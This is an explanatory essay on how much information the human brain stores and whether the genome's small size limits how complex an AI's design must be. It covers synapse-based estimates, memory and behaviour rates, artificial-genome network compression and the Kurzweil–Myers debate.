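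Models of memory networks therefore give lower figures. In 1969 David Willshaw and colleagues analysed a network whose synapses are either on or off, and found that it can store and retrieve at most about 0.69 bits per synapse. At that rate, 10¹⁴ synapses would hold about nine terabytes. *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses* (Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel, 2014) extends this kind of calculation to networks shown each pattern only once or several times. Finer gradations of strength might not add much. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* (Barrett and van Rossum, 2008) found that synapses with a limited set of strengths can store about as much as ones with unlimited, continuous strengths, provided that each neuron has fewer than a critical number of synapses, which is comparable to the numbers in real brains.

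*Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections* finds that groups of synapses in a model network can hold information that isn't in any of them individually. Measuring what each synapse stores and adding up the results can therefore miss some of the information. The total still can't exceed the number of bits needed to specify the states of all the synapses.

### What people remember

Another approach is to ignore the hardware and estimate how much information enters the brain over a lifetime. The mathematician John von Neumann did this in *The Computer and the Brain* (1958) and got 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits. He assumed that each of 10¹⁰ nerve cells takes in 14 bits a second for 2 × 10⁹ seconds (about 60 years), and that the brain never really forgets anything. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, describes the result as a count of all the nerve impulses in a lifetime and considers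 it almost certainly too high.

The number of synapses supports Merkle, because each synapse would have to store at least 280,000 bits to keep everything in von Neumann's count. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that the optic nerve can carry up to 100 million bits per second, based on a million fibres that each fire 50 times a second and transmit two bits per spike. At that rate, one eye would send 2 × 10¹⁷ bits in 60 years, which is more than five times the length of the longest wiring list above and more than the brain could keep.

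Psychologist Thomas Landauer instead measured what people retain. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), he analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and short passages of music. Merkle explains that the researchers tested them minutes to days later, often with true/false or multiple-choice questions so that even a vague memory would count. They often gave the same questions to people who hadn't seen the material, to measure how many answers a person could guess correctly. Landauer converted the difference in scores into bits and divided by the time spent studying. The result was close to two bits per second for every kind of material.

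The picture experiments show how a test score can be converted into bits. *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* (Ferrara, Furlong and colleagues, 2017) applied Landauer's model to children aged four and six. The children looked at 100 pictures for three seconds each, then said which of two pictures they had seen before. When the new picture showed a different kind of object, they were right 96.5% of the time.

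In the model, memory assigns each picture a random code of b bits. A child makes a mistake only if the new picture has the same code as one of the 100 old ones and the child then guesses wrong. Half of such guesses are wrong, so an error rate of 3.5% means that codes coincide in 7% of the tests. Each of the 100 stored codes must then have about one chance in 1,400 of matching the new picture. Since 2 to the power 10.4 is about 1,400, b is about 10.4.

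Landauer analysed large experiments with adults and estimated that they retained 10 to 14 bits per picture. At five seconds per picture, the viewing time in an experiment with 10,000 scenes, that is two to three bits per second. Someone who retained two bits per second for 16 hours a day would collect 2.9 × 10⁹ bits in 70 years. Landauer's estimates of what an adult remembers, which also account for forgetting, were around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes.

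The method measures only the information that the test requires. Ferrara and colleagues also tried harder pairs, such as a whole lemon and a sliced one, and the children still chose correctly about 87% of the time. Under an assumption from earlier research on adults, remembering that much detail takes 14.4 bits per picture, or nearly five bits per second. Merkle notes that Landauer didn't measure skills such as riding a bicycle, but thinks the lifetime estimate is probably right to within a factor of ten. That seems fair for facts and images that people can recognise, but there is much less evidence about skills.

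### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister reach a similarly small number from how fast people act. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character conveys only about one bit, so the rate is about ten bits per second. Tasks that separate perception from movement give similar results, which suggests that slow fingers are not the reason for the low rate. One champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the rate was about 18 bits per second.

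Some activities in their survey are faster, including reading at 28 to 45 bits per second and recognising objects at 30 to 50. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the ten-bit figure contested and lists other published rates for conscious thought, such as 40 and 52. These differences are small compared with a gap of many thousands. A person who absorbed ten bits a second for 100 years, without sleeping or forgetting, would take in 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under four gigabytes.

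A more serious objection is that these tasks leave out most of what the brain does. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei calls the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thinks that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has an interest in the answer, estimates that just describing a person's posture takes 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, sampled ten times a second. The estimate is too high, because joints move together and each position is easy to predict from the one before. Even at that rate, 100 years would produce only 180 gigabytes, about 1/300 of the lowest estimate based on synaptic strengths.

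Posture is also a bodily action that need not leave a lasting trace in the brain. It is harder to tell how much the brain learns without a person noticing. Zheng and Meister address this using an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and their visual cortex partly rewired itself to match. Kittens normally see edges at all angles across 180 degrees, but these saw only a range of about 40. Learning that fact perfectly takes log₂(180/40), or about two bits. Zheng and Meister argue that other visual statistics take just as few bits to learn, because they are much the same everywhere in the field of view.

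The kitten experiment covers only one simple statistic, so it is weak evidence about everything a brain absorbs in childhood. Zheng and Meister accept that unnoticed learning could exceed ten bits per second, but say nobody has made a convincing proposal for how. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) notes that the existing rates all come from people acting through a natural body in a task with a fixed set of responses. The four-gigabyte figure is therefore a good limit on what people can knowingly take in, but a much less certain one on everything they learn.

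| Method | Bits | Bytes | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's lifetime input | 3 × 10²⁰ | 35 million TB | Every signal that reaches a nerve cell, with no forgetting |
| Wiring | 3 × 10¹⁵ to 2 × 10¹⁶ | 350–3,000 TB | The target of every synapse |
| Synaptic strengths | 4 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ | 50–590 TB | The distinguishable sizes of every synapse |
| Ten bits per second for 100 years | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 4 GB | All that a person could knowingly take in, with no forgetting |
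| Landauer's memory tests | 10⁹ | 125 MB | What an adult can show they remember |

### Redundancy in the wiring

Redundancy, such as repeated wiring, could account for much of the gap between the wiring and memory figures. Zheng and Meister note that the human retina has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types. Cells of each type are spread evenly across the retina, and their types determine which cells connect, so describing one patch and how it repeats would cover most of the wiring.

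The brain's repeated parts can share one design, but each holds its own information, so repetition doesn't make them spare. In the primate retina, just one cell of each type covers any given point in the field of view, and a small stroke in the visual cortex can leave a person blind in part of that field.

Connectomes, which are maps of all the connections in a nervous system or a piece of one, now let researchers check how regular real wiring is. In 2024, the FlyWire project published a connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. The project sorted the neurons into roughly 8,400 types. A table of which neuron connects to which would have 19 billion entries, while a table of which type connects to which would have about 70 million, or 270 times fewer. The shorter table leaves out which individual cells of each type connect. Many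 types have only two neurons, one on each side of the brain, so most of the saving comes from the types that repeat many times.

Mammalian cortex seems to be less rigid. In 2025 the MICrONS project published its map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with around half a billion synapses. Zhuokun Ding and colleagues used it to show that neurons with similar responses to images are more likely to connect, even after allowing for how close together their fibres run. A rule of this kind saves little space. If it doubles the probability of a particular connection, listing that connection takes one bit fewer than the 24 to 28 calculated above. Rules have to predict individual connections almost exactly to shorten the list a great deal.

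The general pattern of connections is easier to capture. In *Decoding Cortical Microcircuits*, Liu, Li and Chen (2025) trained a neural network on 3,285 columns of 80 to 100 neurons each from the MICrONS data. The network compressed each column's table of connections, with up to 10,000 yes-or-no entries, into 32 numbers and rebuilt a table from them. New circuits generated this way resembled real ones in features such as how many connections each neuron has and how tightly they cluster. They also did better on computing tasks than random networks with equally dense connections.

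This is evidence that some of what matters about a circuit is in its overall pattern, but it doesn't mean that 32 numbers can store a piece of cortex, because the neural network that turns them back into a circuit also contains a lot of information. Liu and colleagues also left out synapse strengths, neuron types and every connection to cells outside the column, and an animal's memories could depend on those details.

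Some connections can differ without much effect on behaviour. In 2021, Daniel Witvliet and colleagues mapped the brains of eight genetically identical worms of different ages and found that each one's wiring was partly unique. Flies differ too, mostly in their weaker connections. A complete list of a brain's connections has to include the ones that vary, even though many of these may be accidents of growth. Nobody yet knows what share of human connections is accidental in this way, because nobody has mapped whole human brains to compare.

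Capacity that holds no memories may still be useful. Landauer suggested that people can recall facts so flexibly and creatively because the brain's capacity is so much larger than what it has to store. Zheng and Meister likewise think the extra capacity lets the brain use learning methods that store information inefficiently. If they are right, 10⁹ bits could be a fair estimate of what a person remembers but far too low for the hardware needed to learn and use it. Merkle, however, concluded from Landauer's figure in 1988 that a device with human abilities would need little more hardware than people already had, if they knew how to organise it.

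## How a small genome can build a large brain

The human genome is too small to hold a list of the brain's connections, even if it held nothing else. Listing the connections of the cortex alone would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, and the genome's capacity is only about 6 × 10⁹. Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, named this mismatch the genomic bottleneck in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). He put it at six orders of magnitude or more for the whole brain, though his inputs (3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits of wiring and three billion base pairs) give a factor of about 600,000. If only the 8.2% of the genome that selection preserves carries instructions, the factor rises to seven million.

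In a small enough animal, the genome is not a bottleneck, because it has room to list every connection in the brain. Shuvaev and colleagues give the example of the worm *C. elegans*, whose genome has a capacity of 2 × 10⁸ bits, about 2,000 times the 9 × 10⁴ bits needed for the wiring table of its 302 neurons. The human genome is some 30 times as long as the worm's, but the human brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons.

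Zador uses the worm as the extreme case, in which a genome can serve as a lookup table and individuals of an inbred strain have largely the same wiring. The differences Witvliet found between worms make this less convincing. *Emergence of clustered synapses during the development of a nervous system* found that genetically identical adults have only about 40% of their synapse clusters in common, or about 50% excluding neurons that share just a few synapses. *Comparative connectomics of two distantly related nematode species* allowed for this variability by counting a connection as typical of *C. elegans* only if it appeared in all ten available samples. The worm's genome has room for a complete list of connections, so lack of space can't explain why its wiring varies. Its growth seems to follow rules that leave some connections to chance.

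Chance reduces how much of the wiring the genome has to specify. If growth left nothing to chance or experience, the genome plus a description of the egg and the relevant physics would be a program that prints the whole wiring list, so the list's Kolmogorov complexity could not exceed the length of that program, however many synapses there were. Chance and experience can add as much detail as the brain can hold without drawing it from the genome.

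Much of a fly's wiring seems to be detail of this kind. According to *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, more than half of the connections in one fly's brain don't reappear in another's. The strong, reliable connections make up only 7% to 16% of the total but contain 50% to 70% of the synapses.

### How rules replace a list

A wiring rule can be short because it applies to every neuron that meets its conditions. The simplest rules use distance, such as connecting each neuron to its nearest neighbours in a grid. Shuvaev and colleagues show that adding a second condition, such as connecting only to neighbours of a different type, gives a more complex network. In real cortex, a distance rule would likely set the probability that two neurons connect. *Structural characteristics of local cortical networks wired by distance dependent connectivity rules* cites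 an estimate by Valentino Braitenberg and Almut Schüz that two adjacent pyramidal neurons, the most common type in the cortex, connect with a probability of 0.63 to 0.87. Experiments on local connections have given conflicting results, so nobody knows the exact rule.

Molecular labels allow more specific wiring. Neurons carry proteins on their surfaces, and a growing fibre can recognise a suitable partner by the proteins it meets. Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, describe this with a formula:

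W = H(X O Xᵀ)

Here X is a table showing which of G genes are active in each of N neurons, and O is a G-by-G table showing which pairs of gene products promote a connection. Multiplying the tables gives a score for each pair of neurons, and H converts a positive score into a connection and any other score into none. Suppose the only "yes" entry in O links gene 1 to gene 2. Every neuron in which gene 1 is active then connects to every neuron in which gene 2 is active, however many there are. With 1,000 genes, O would have a million yes-or-no entries, or 125 kilobytes.

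The genome couldn't store X, which has a row for every neuron. Instead, cells acquire their labels as the embryo grows, partly from their position. Barabási and colleagues model this by giving each gene a centre and having its activity fade with distance from that point. On a flat sheet of cells, three numbers describe a gene's activity, two for the position of the centre and one for the spread, so the length of the description doesn't depend on the number of neurons.

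The same rules can build many copies of a circuit. Zador mentions a long-standing idea that the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, consists of repeated versions of one basic circuit. He notes that the visual and auditory areas have similar wiring. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes an experiment in which Stöckl, Lang and Maass specified only how likely each type of cell was to connect to nearby cells of each other type. They used simulated evolution to find good probabilities, and networks built from these could carry out basic computations and control movement without learning.

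Activity in the growing brain can refine the wiring that these rules produce. Gradients of molecular labels guide fibres from the eye to roughly the right places in the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that handles vision. Spontaneous bursts of activity and competition between the fibres then sharpen this rough map before the eyes open. But Barabási and colleagues cite evidence that activity sometimes plays only a minor role. In ferrets, neurons that respond to edges at particular angles appear before the eyes open, even when experimenters silence the spontaneous activity.

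If short rules generate a brain's wiring, that wiring should be compressible. *Compression-based inference of network motif sets* tested this on the connectomes of several small animals and found significant regularities, including many pairs of neurons that connect in both directions. Some connectomes also contained small circuits that recur more often than expected by chance, but the connectomes from the worm's head did not.

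### Zador's argument that most behaviour is innate

Zador argues that animals don't have time to start with rough wiring and learn everything else. If they did, the bottleneck would matter less. A colt can walk within hours of birth, a squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months, and spiders can hunt from the start. One image-recognition system of the time trained on more than ten million labelled examples. To get that many, a child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, for a year.

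His clearest example of inherited behaviour comes from deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. Mice raised by a foster mother of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig.

Selection should favour innate abilities where the environment is stable. In Zador's example, one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while a competitor starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If both perform equally well as adults, the first species wins because more of its young survive that month and its generations are shorter. The second can win if learning makes its adults perform better. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

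Many abilities are partly innate and partly learned. Young rats form a map of their surroundings in the hippocampus the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is innate. They still have to learn the map of each place. Zador describes this as two nested loops. In the outer loop, evolution changes the brain's wiring rules over generations, and in the inner loop, each animal learns during its life.

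This evidence is strongest for insects and other short-lived animals. Zador calls humans an outlier because they spend so long learning, and he accepts that some undiscovered way of learning without labels may explain part of what young animals can do. The argument shows that a genome can encode a great deal of useful behaviour, but it doesn't establish what share of adult human ability is encoded this way.

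Zador also suggests that the genome's small size may be an advantage. A network with too many free parameters can fit accidental details of its training examples and then fail on new ones. Engineers prevent this with constraints called regularisers, and a small genome might similarly keep only the wiring rules that work in many situations. He notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long as the human one, so human ancestors could have evolved a longer genome if it had been useful.

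The lungfish is weak evidence, because a very long genome need not contain longer instructions. By Graur's reasoning, the functional genome may be small because harmful mutations would degrade a much larger one, whether or not its small size helps animals cope with new situations.

### Compressing a network through an artificial genome

Shuvaev and colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks. A large network, the p-network (for phenotype), performs the task. A much smaller g-network (for genome) takes the labels of two neurons in the p-network and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running the g-network on every pair of neurons produces all of the p-network's weights.

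Their first task was recognising handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The p-network had 784 inputs, one for each pixel, a middle layer of 800 units, and ten outputs, for a total of 636,010 parameters. Each unit had a ten-bit label, which for an input gave the pixel's row and column. The small networks that generated the p-network had 1,973 parameters in total, 322 times fewer.

The two networks train in turn:

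1. The p-network starts with random weights and trains briefly on the task, in this case on 10,000 images.
2. The g-network trains to predict the p-network's new weights from the labels. It has too few parameters to match them all.
3. The g-network generates a complete set of weights, which replaces the p-network's own.
4. The p-network trains again from those weights, and the cycle repeats 500 times.

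The repetition matters because an ordinary trained network need not have weights that any short rule could generate. Each cycle pushes the p-network towards weights that are both useful and easy to generate. Shuvaev and colleagues write the goal as minimising

J = E₀(G) + γH(G),

where E₀ is the p-network's error before it has trained on its own, H is the amount of information in the genome G, and γ sets how much genome size counts. In practice they chose a size for the g-network and minimised the error. Trained weights feed back into the artificial genome, which doesn't happen in animals, so the method imitates the result of evolution and not its mechanism.

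| Task | Parameters in the p-network | Compression | Performance before further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% correct, against 98% for an ordinary trained network |
| MNIST | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79%, against 98% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76%, against 89% |
| BeamRider (a video game) | 3.3 million | 492-fold | almost as good as a trained network |
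| BeamRider | 3.3 million | about 3,500-fold | still almost as good |
| HalfCheetah (a simulated running animal) | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | close to a trained network |

A network with random weights would score about 10% on either image task. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated MNIST weights, the score fell to that level, so the g-network had encoded the arrangement of the weights as well as their overall distribution.

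The head start didn't make the networks learn faster. On CIFAR-10, a compressed network followed the same learning curve as a randomly initialized one, but started further along it. Reusing the generated weights for a different task gave mixed results. Weights from the digit task slowed learning on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format, as though the network first had to unlearn the digits.

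The weights generated for CIFAR-10 did help with SVHN, a set of street photographs of house numbers, cutting training from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying all the original weights worked equally well but required 92 times as many parameters. When Shuvaev and colleagues transferred only the first layer, the generated weights did better than the copied ones, reaching 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes instead of 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers was worse than starting with random weights, probably because those layers had specialised in the CIFAR-10 categories.

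HalfCheetah provides the best evidence that a bottleneck can act as a regulariser. Ordinary networks often learned to tumble on their heads or slide on their backs, which earned high scores. The compressed ones learned only normal running. When the experimenters increased gravity by 50%, the compressed networks did badly at first but recovered much sooner than the ordinary ones, which had to unlearn tumbling and sliding. The compression was only 4.9-fold, so this result is little evidence about a bottleneck as tight as the genome's.

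### From a thousandfold to a millionfold

Compression of hundreds or a few thousand times is far less than the roughly millionfold mismatch between the genome and the brain. The ratios also partly reflect how oversized the original networks were. Barabási and colleagues report that a network with no middle layer and 7,840 weights can learn to classify 93% of MNIST digits correctly. The 1,973 parameters that gave 94% are a 322-fold reduction from the original network but only a fourfold reduction from this smaller one. The count of 1,973 also leaves out the layout of the p-network and the labelling scheme, which the researchers chose by hand.

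Barabási and colleagues used their own rules based on gene activity to compress a network 4,000-fold, to about 150 parameters, and it still exceeded 80% accuracy on MNIST. But a generic method that builds the weights from random numbers and a few learned values did about as well on the same network. High compression on MNIST may therefore depend more on how easy the task is than on resemblance to biology.

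Barabási and colleagues also show that compact rules can prepare a network to learn. They trained their network for two steps on one example of each of five unfamiliar characters, then tested it on new examples. They adjusted the wiring rules to improve accuracy after this training, whereas Shuvaev and colleagues had aimed for high accuracy before training. Rules with a tenth as many parameters as an ordinary network gave slightly higher accuracy (90.5% against 89.5%). At 1,000-fold compression, accuracy fell to 83.2%.

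Much higher ratios are possible if the rules stay about the same length as the network grows. Shuvaev and colleagues note that each label needs only log₂N bits for N neurons, so 37 bits would be enough to tell 86 billion neurons apart. The label length sets a minimum size for the g-network, but a g-network that produces a useful circuit might have to be far larger.

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, measured how the number of trained parameters grows with the length of a task in a small case. Their network had to remember a stream of binary digits, and it gained a new module of 20 to 80 neurons each time the task required a longer memory. When they trained the links between modules directly, the number of parameters was proportional to the length of the task and to the square of the module size. When a g-network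 generated the links, the number of parameters stayed almost constant as the task got longer, although some g-networks were slow to start learning. The longer tasks were extensions of the shorter ones, so the g-network's rules had to encode little that was new. The rules for a brain may have to grow more, because a brain does many unrelated things.

A genome also has to produce a nervous system that works at every age, since an animal has to feed before it reaches adulthood. In *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026) used a small generator network to compute the weight of the connection between two neurons from their positions and the animal's age. Generators optimised for a single age generally failed at others. Those optimised for three ages often also worked at the ages in between, where the simulated animal could follow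 moving stripes or approach a light. The researchers decided in advance when and where each neuron would appear, which a real genome also has to control.

*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that networks grown from a compact set of developmental instructions had an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over randomly wired ones. Learning during a network's lifetime added to this advantage, but its initial wiring mattered most. The paper includes no comparison with other compact encodings, so the benefit might come from short rules in general rather than from imitating growth.

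An animal's genome, in a suitable egg and environment, is enough to grow a working brain. It is less clear how much of the millionfold gap the rules have to close. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024), from Zador's laboratory, points out that in the earlier model each genome produces exactly one connectome. A rule such as "connect to about 10% of nearby neurons" would leave the individual connections to chance, so the genome would not have to encode them.

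### The genome as a generative model

In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) argue that the usual metaphors for the genome are misleading. Each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building, but the genome contains no map of the body. The word "program" suggests explicit steps with a fixed outcome, yet genetically identical animals turn out differently even in nearly identical conditions. A recipe is closer, since a baker sets up the right conditions and lets chemistry do the rest, but the metaphor explains little about how the genome sets up the conditions for development.

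They propose instead that the genome encodes a generative model, and compare it to a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network. The first half of the network compresses its training data, such as pictures of horses, through a narrow middle layer, and the second half expands the result back into a picture. The middle layer has room only for the general features of horses, and expanding slightly different values from it produces pictures of new horses. In the analogy, evolution does the compressing, DNA holds the compressed description, and the growing embryo expands it.

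The analogy is loose in places. An autoencoder learns its compressed description from data, whereas an animal inherits one. The embryo must also build its own decoder as it grows, because each new type of cell contains different proteins and uses different parts of the DNA. Mitchell and Cheney don't claim that the genome is literally an autoencoder, and they acknowledge the danger of explaining biology with whatever technology is newest.

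Mitchell and Cheney's account shows why the full instructions are longer than the genome. The genome doesn't have to encode how proteins fold, how cells stick together or how membranes stretch, because physics determines these. It also needs an egg that already contains the right proteins, although the mother's DNA directed their production. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the genome is a program for one particular machine, made of cells and their surroundings. Running the same design on a different machine would require a translator of some fixed but unknown length. Mitchell and Cheney leave open how much of development results from the self-organising physics of cells. They note that anyone who evolves artificial organisms on a computer has to supply a virtual physics too.

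## Whether genome size limits how complex an AI's design must be

A human genome is short, and in the right surroundings it produces a working brain. Kurzweil concludes that the software for an AI with human abilities need not be very long either. Ganapati, in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, reported his calculation from a conference in 2010:

1. The design of the brain is in the genome.
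2. The genome holds about 800 million bytes, which shrink to about 50 million after removing redundancies and compressing the rest.
3. About half of that concerns the brain.
4. So the brain's design takes about 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code.

The neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough. Kurzweil added that even a perfect simulation of the brain would do nothing until someone trained it. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* also distinguishes the brain's initial design from what it learns. The chapter *Achieving the Software of Human Intelligence* puts the compressed genome at 30 to 100 million bytes and attributes slightly more than half of that to the brain's initial state. It estimates that contact with the world then makes the brain about a billion times more complex than the genome. His limit therefore applies to the brain's initial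 design.

Fifty million bytes is a fair size for the functional genome, although compressing the genome can't produce that figure, and the brain's share depends on how you divide up genes that many organs use. The conversion to lines of code allows 25 bytes per line, which is reasonable for code as programmers write it, but Kurzweil's 25 million bytes are supposed to be what remains after compression. Ordinary code is full of repeated names and patterns, so a compressor can shrink it several times over. If the code were compressed too, 25 million bytes would correspond to several million lines.

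In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, John Carmack, a video game programmer who started a company to develop artificial general intelligence, expects a much smaller program, with a few tens of thousands of lines of source code that one person could write. He puts a person's DNA at less than a gigabyte and the brain's part of it at about 40 megabytes. At 25 bytes per line, that part would make 1.6 million lines, so his estimate doesn't follow from genome size alone. He also relies on the DNA not being "tightly coded" and on the core logic of systems such as GPT-3 taking only thousands of lines. He notes that those programs run on a large framework of supporting software, which his count leaves out. The genome depends on a supporting framework too, and critics of Kurzweil's argument think Kurzweil left out most of it.

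### The dispute between Kurzweil and Myers

PZ Myers, a developmental biologist, rejected the first premise in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. He described the genome as a collection of molecular tools and conditional rules that let cells respond to their surroundings. The brain takes shape as billions of cells interact, and what each cell does depends on its neighbours and its history. In Myers's terms, the genome is only data, and the program is the whole process of development. He concluded that Kurzweil would have to simulate all of development to get a brain out of his code.

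Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from DNA. He was answering people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code, and genome size was one of several reasons he gave for thinking the design was simpler. He argued that the genome limits how much information the brain contains before it interacts with its environment. He also pointed out that the brain repeats many of its structures. The cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times.

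Myers was not satisfied, and argued in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* that the size of a seed of information doesn't limit the complexity of the result if the seed starts a process and later interactions keep adding information. You can't work out how much information is in the operating systems and games that run on an Intel processor by counting its transistors, and a perfect copy of the processor wouldn't come with the games.

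He is right that the adult brain contains a great deal of information that no genome does. But Kurzweil had already excluded what a person learns, and the processor analogy fits Kurzweil's position quite well, since the processor corresponds to the brain's design and the software to what the brain learns later. Programmers have to write a game, but a child learns a language by living among people who speak it. Likewise, an AI with an equally good starting design and suitable data would not need anyone to write out its knowledge by hand.

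Myers also objected to the argument from repetition. He argued that pyramidal neurons look alike but each is unique, that the differences matter, and that the genome doesn't specify them. An array of identical modules, he said, would not work as a brain. This is a good objection to a program that makes identical copies, but one line of code that draws random numbers can make every neuron different, and learning can then make use of some of the differences. Only a program meant to reproduce a particular person's brain would need to contain all the details.

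The neurologist Steven Novella assessed the exchange in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) and sided more with Myers, though he thought Myers had been too harsh. His main objection is that no brain exists before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, binocular vision requires seeing with both eyes, and the language areas need exposure to language. So no one could ever measure the information in a brain that its environment had not yet affected.

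This objection applies more to Kurzweil's wording than to his limit. He could define the design as whatever the genome contributes, and treat light, sound and gravity as inputs, whenever they arrive. The limit would then apply only to an AI that receives inputs as useful as a child's. Some of these inputs are easy to provide. In the kitten experiment that Zheng and Meister discuss, the visual cortex had to learn about two bits of information. Years of conversation with adults are harder to replace.

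### The machine that reads the genome

A more technical objection is that the genome is a program for one particular machine. A computer has no egg cell, womb or chemistry to run it, so the 25 million bytes might be only a small part of what a programmer would have to write.

The theory of Kolmogorov complexity deals with this through the invariance theorem. Let K_U(s) be the length of the shortest program that outputs the string s on machine U, and K_V(s) the same for machine V. Then

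|K_U(s) − K_V(s)| ≤ c,

where c depends on the two machines but not on s. The proof puts a translator, or interpreter, in front of any program for U so that it runs on V, and does the same in the other direction. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses the programming languages LISP and Python as an example and points out that the constant may be large, but stops mattering once the strings are long enough.

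Because the genome has a fixed length, c matters only in relation to the roughly 500 million bits of functional DNA. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's expectation that reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, which would be negligible here. But *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) warns that c can be arbitrarily large in practice. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) shows how to construct an extreme case by changing an ordinary machine so that one very short program makes it print a particular long string. The program can be so short only because the machine's builder put the rest of the information into the machine. If the egg cell were like this, with much of the brain's design contained in its chemistry, the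 size of the genome would tell us very little about how complex that design is.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, replies that the genome also specifies the machinery of the egg and womb. Genes encode the ribosomes that build proteins, the enzymes that copy DNA and the proteins that make a womb. The genome's byte count already includes the design of this machinery, so adding all the information in the egg and womb would count that design twice.

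The reply has a small gap, because an egg needs working ribosomes before it can make new ones. Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, have a similar dependence. A compiler is often written in the language it translates, so building a new one takes a working copy of the old one. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, pointed out that the working copy can carry information missing from the source code. In his example, a compiler's source code defined a special character only in terms of itself. The number that stood for the character survived because each working compiler passed it to the next.

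The table that matches DNA triplets to amino acids is a biological example of this. Genes encode the molecules that do the matching, but a cell can't read those genes correctly unless it already has such molecules. The table takes only about 35 bytes, though, since assigning one of 21 meanings to each of 64 triplets requires 64 × 4.4 bits.

An interpreter would also have to provide the physics and chemistry. Physical laws can be written down briefly, and brains are unlikely to depend on extremely precise values of physical constants, since they keep working despite the random thermal motion of their molecules. In principle, a fairly short program could simulate an embryo atom by atom, but running it would take far more computing power than anyone has.

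Making the interpreter faster can make it much longer. Myers complained in 2010 that biologists couldn't yet predict how a protein folds from its sequence. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that later made this possible for most proteins, has about 93 million parameters, or 186 megabytes at two bytes each. That is more than twice the size of all the functional DNA in the human genome, and AlphaFold handles only one of the steps between a gene and a brain. The genome's size therefore gives a fairly safe upper limit on the length of a program that could take any amount of time to run, but not on the length of one fast enough for people to use.

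AI developers write learning systems directly for computers instead of simulating cells. Such a program could be shorter than the genome, since it needs no instructions for membranes or a blood supply, but the invariance theorem doesn't guarantee that a program faster than a cell simulation will be short.

### Inheritance outside DNA

Byrnes's reply assumes that parents pass on little design information except through DNA, but biologists have identified several other channels. *Extended evolutionary psychology* lists chemical marks on the DNA, proteins and RNA that the mother leaves in the egg, cell structures that act as templates for their own copies, learned behaviour, and symbols. *The principles of systems biology* argues that inheritance does not happen through DNA alone, and gives membranes as an example. Genes are templates only for RNA and proteins, not for the fatty molecules in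 a membrane, and membranes can serve as their own templates. *Inheritance through the cytoplasm* (Camus, Alexander-Lawrie and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless holds that the DNA in the nucleus encodes most of the heritable information in cells like ours.

These works don't quantify the extra information, but we can calculate rough upper limits. The best-known chemical mark on DNA, the methyl group, attaches mainly where a C comes before a G, and the human genome has about 28 million such places. At one bit each, they could hold 3.5 megabytes, and the embryo erases most of the marks soon after fertilisation. Recording the proportions of 1,000 kinds of fatty molecule in a membrane, at ten bits each, would take 1.25 kilobytes.

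Structures that copy themselves can pass on differences. In 1965 Janine Beisson and Tracy Sonneborn showed that a *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism covered in tiny hairs, can pass on rows of hairs that point the wrong way, with no change to its DNA. But recording which way a row points takes only one bit. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the chemical marks, the ribosomes and the enzymes together would not change the order of magnitude of his estimate, and these figures support that claim.

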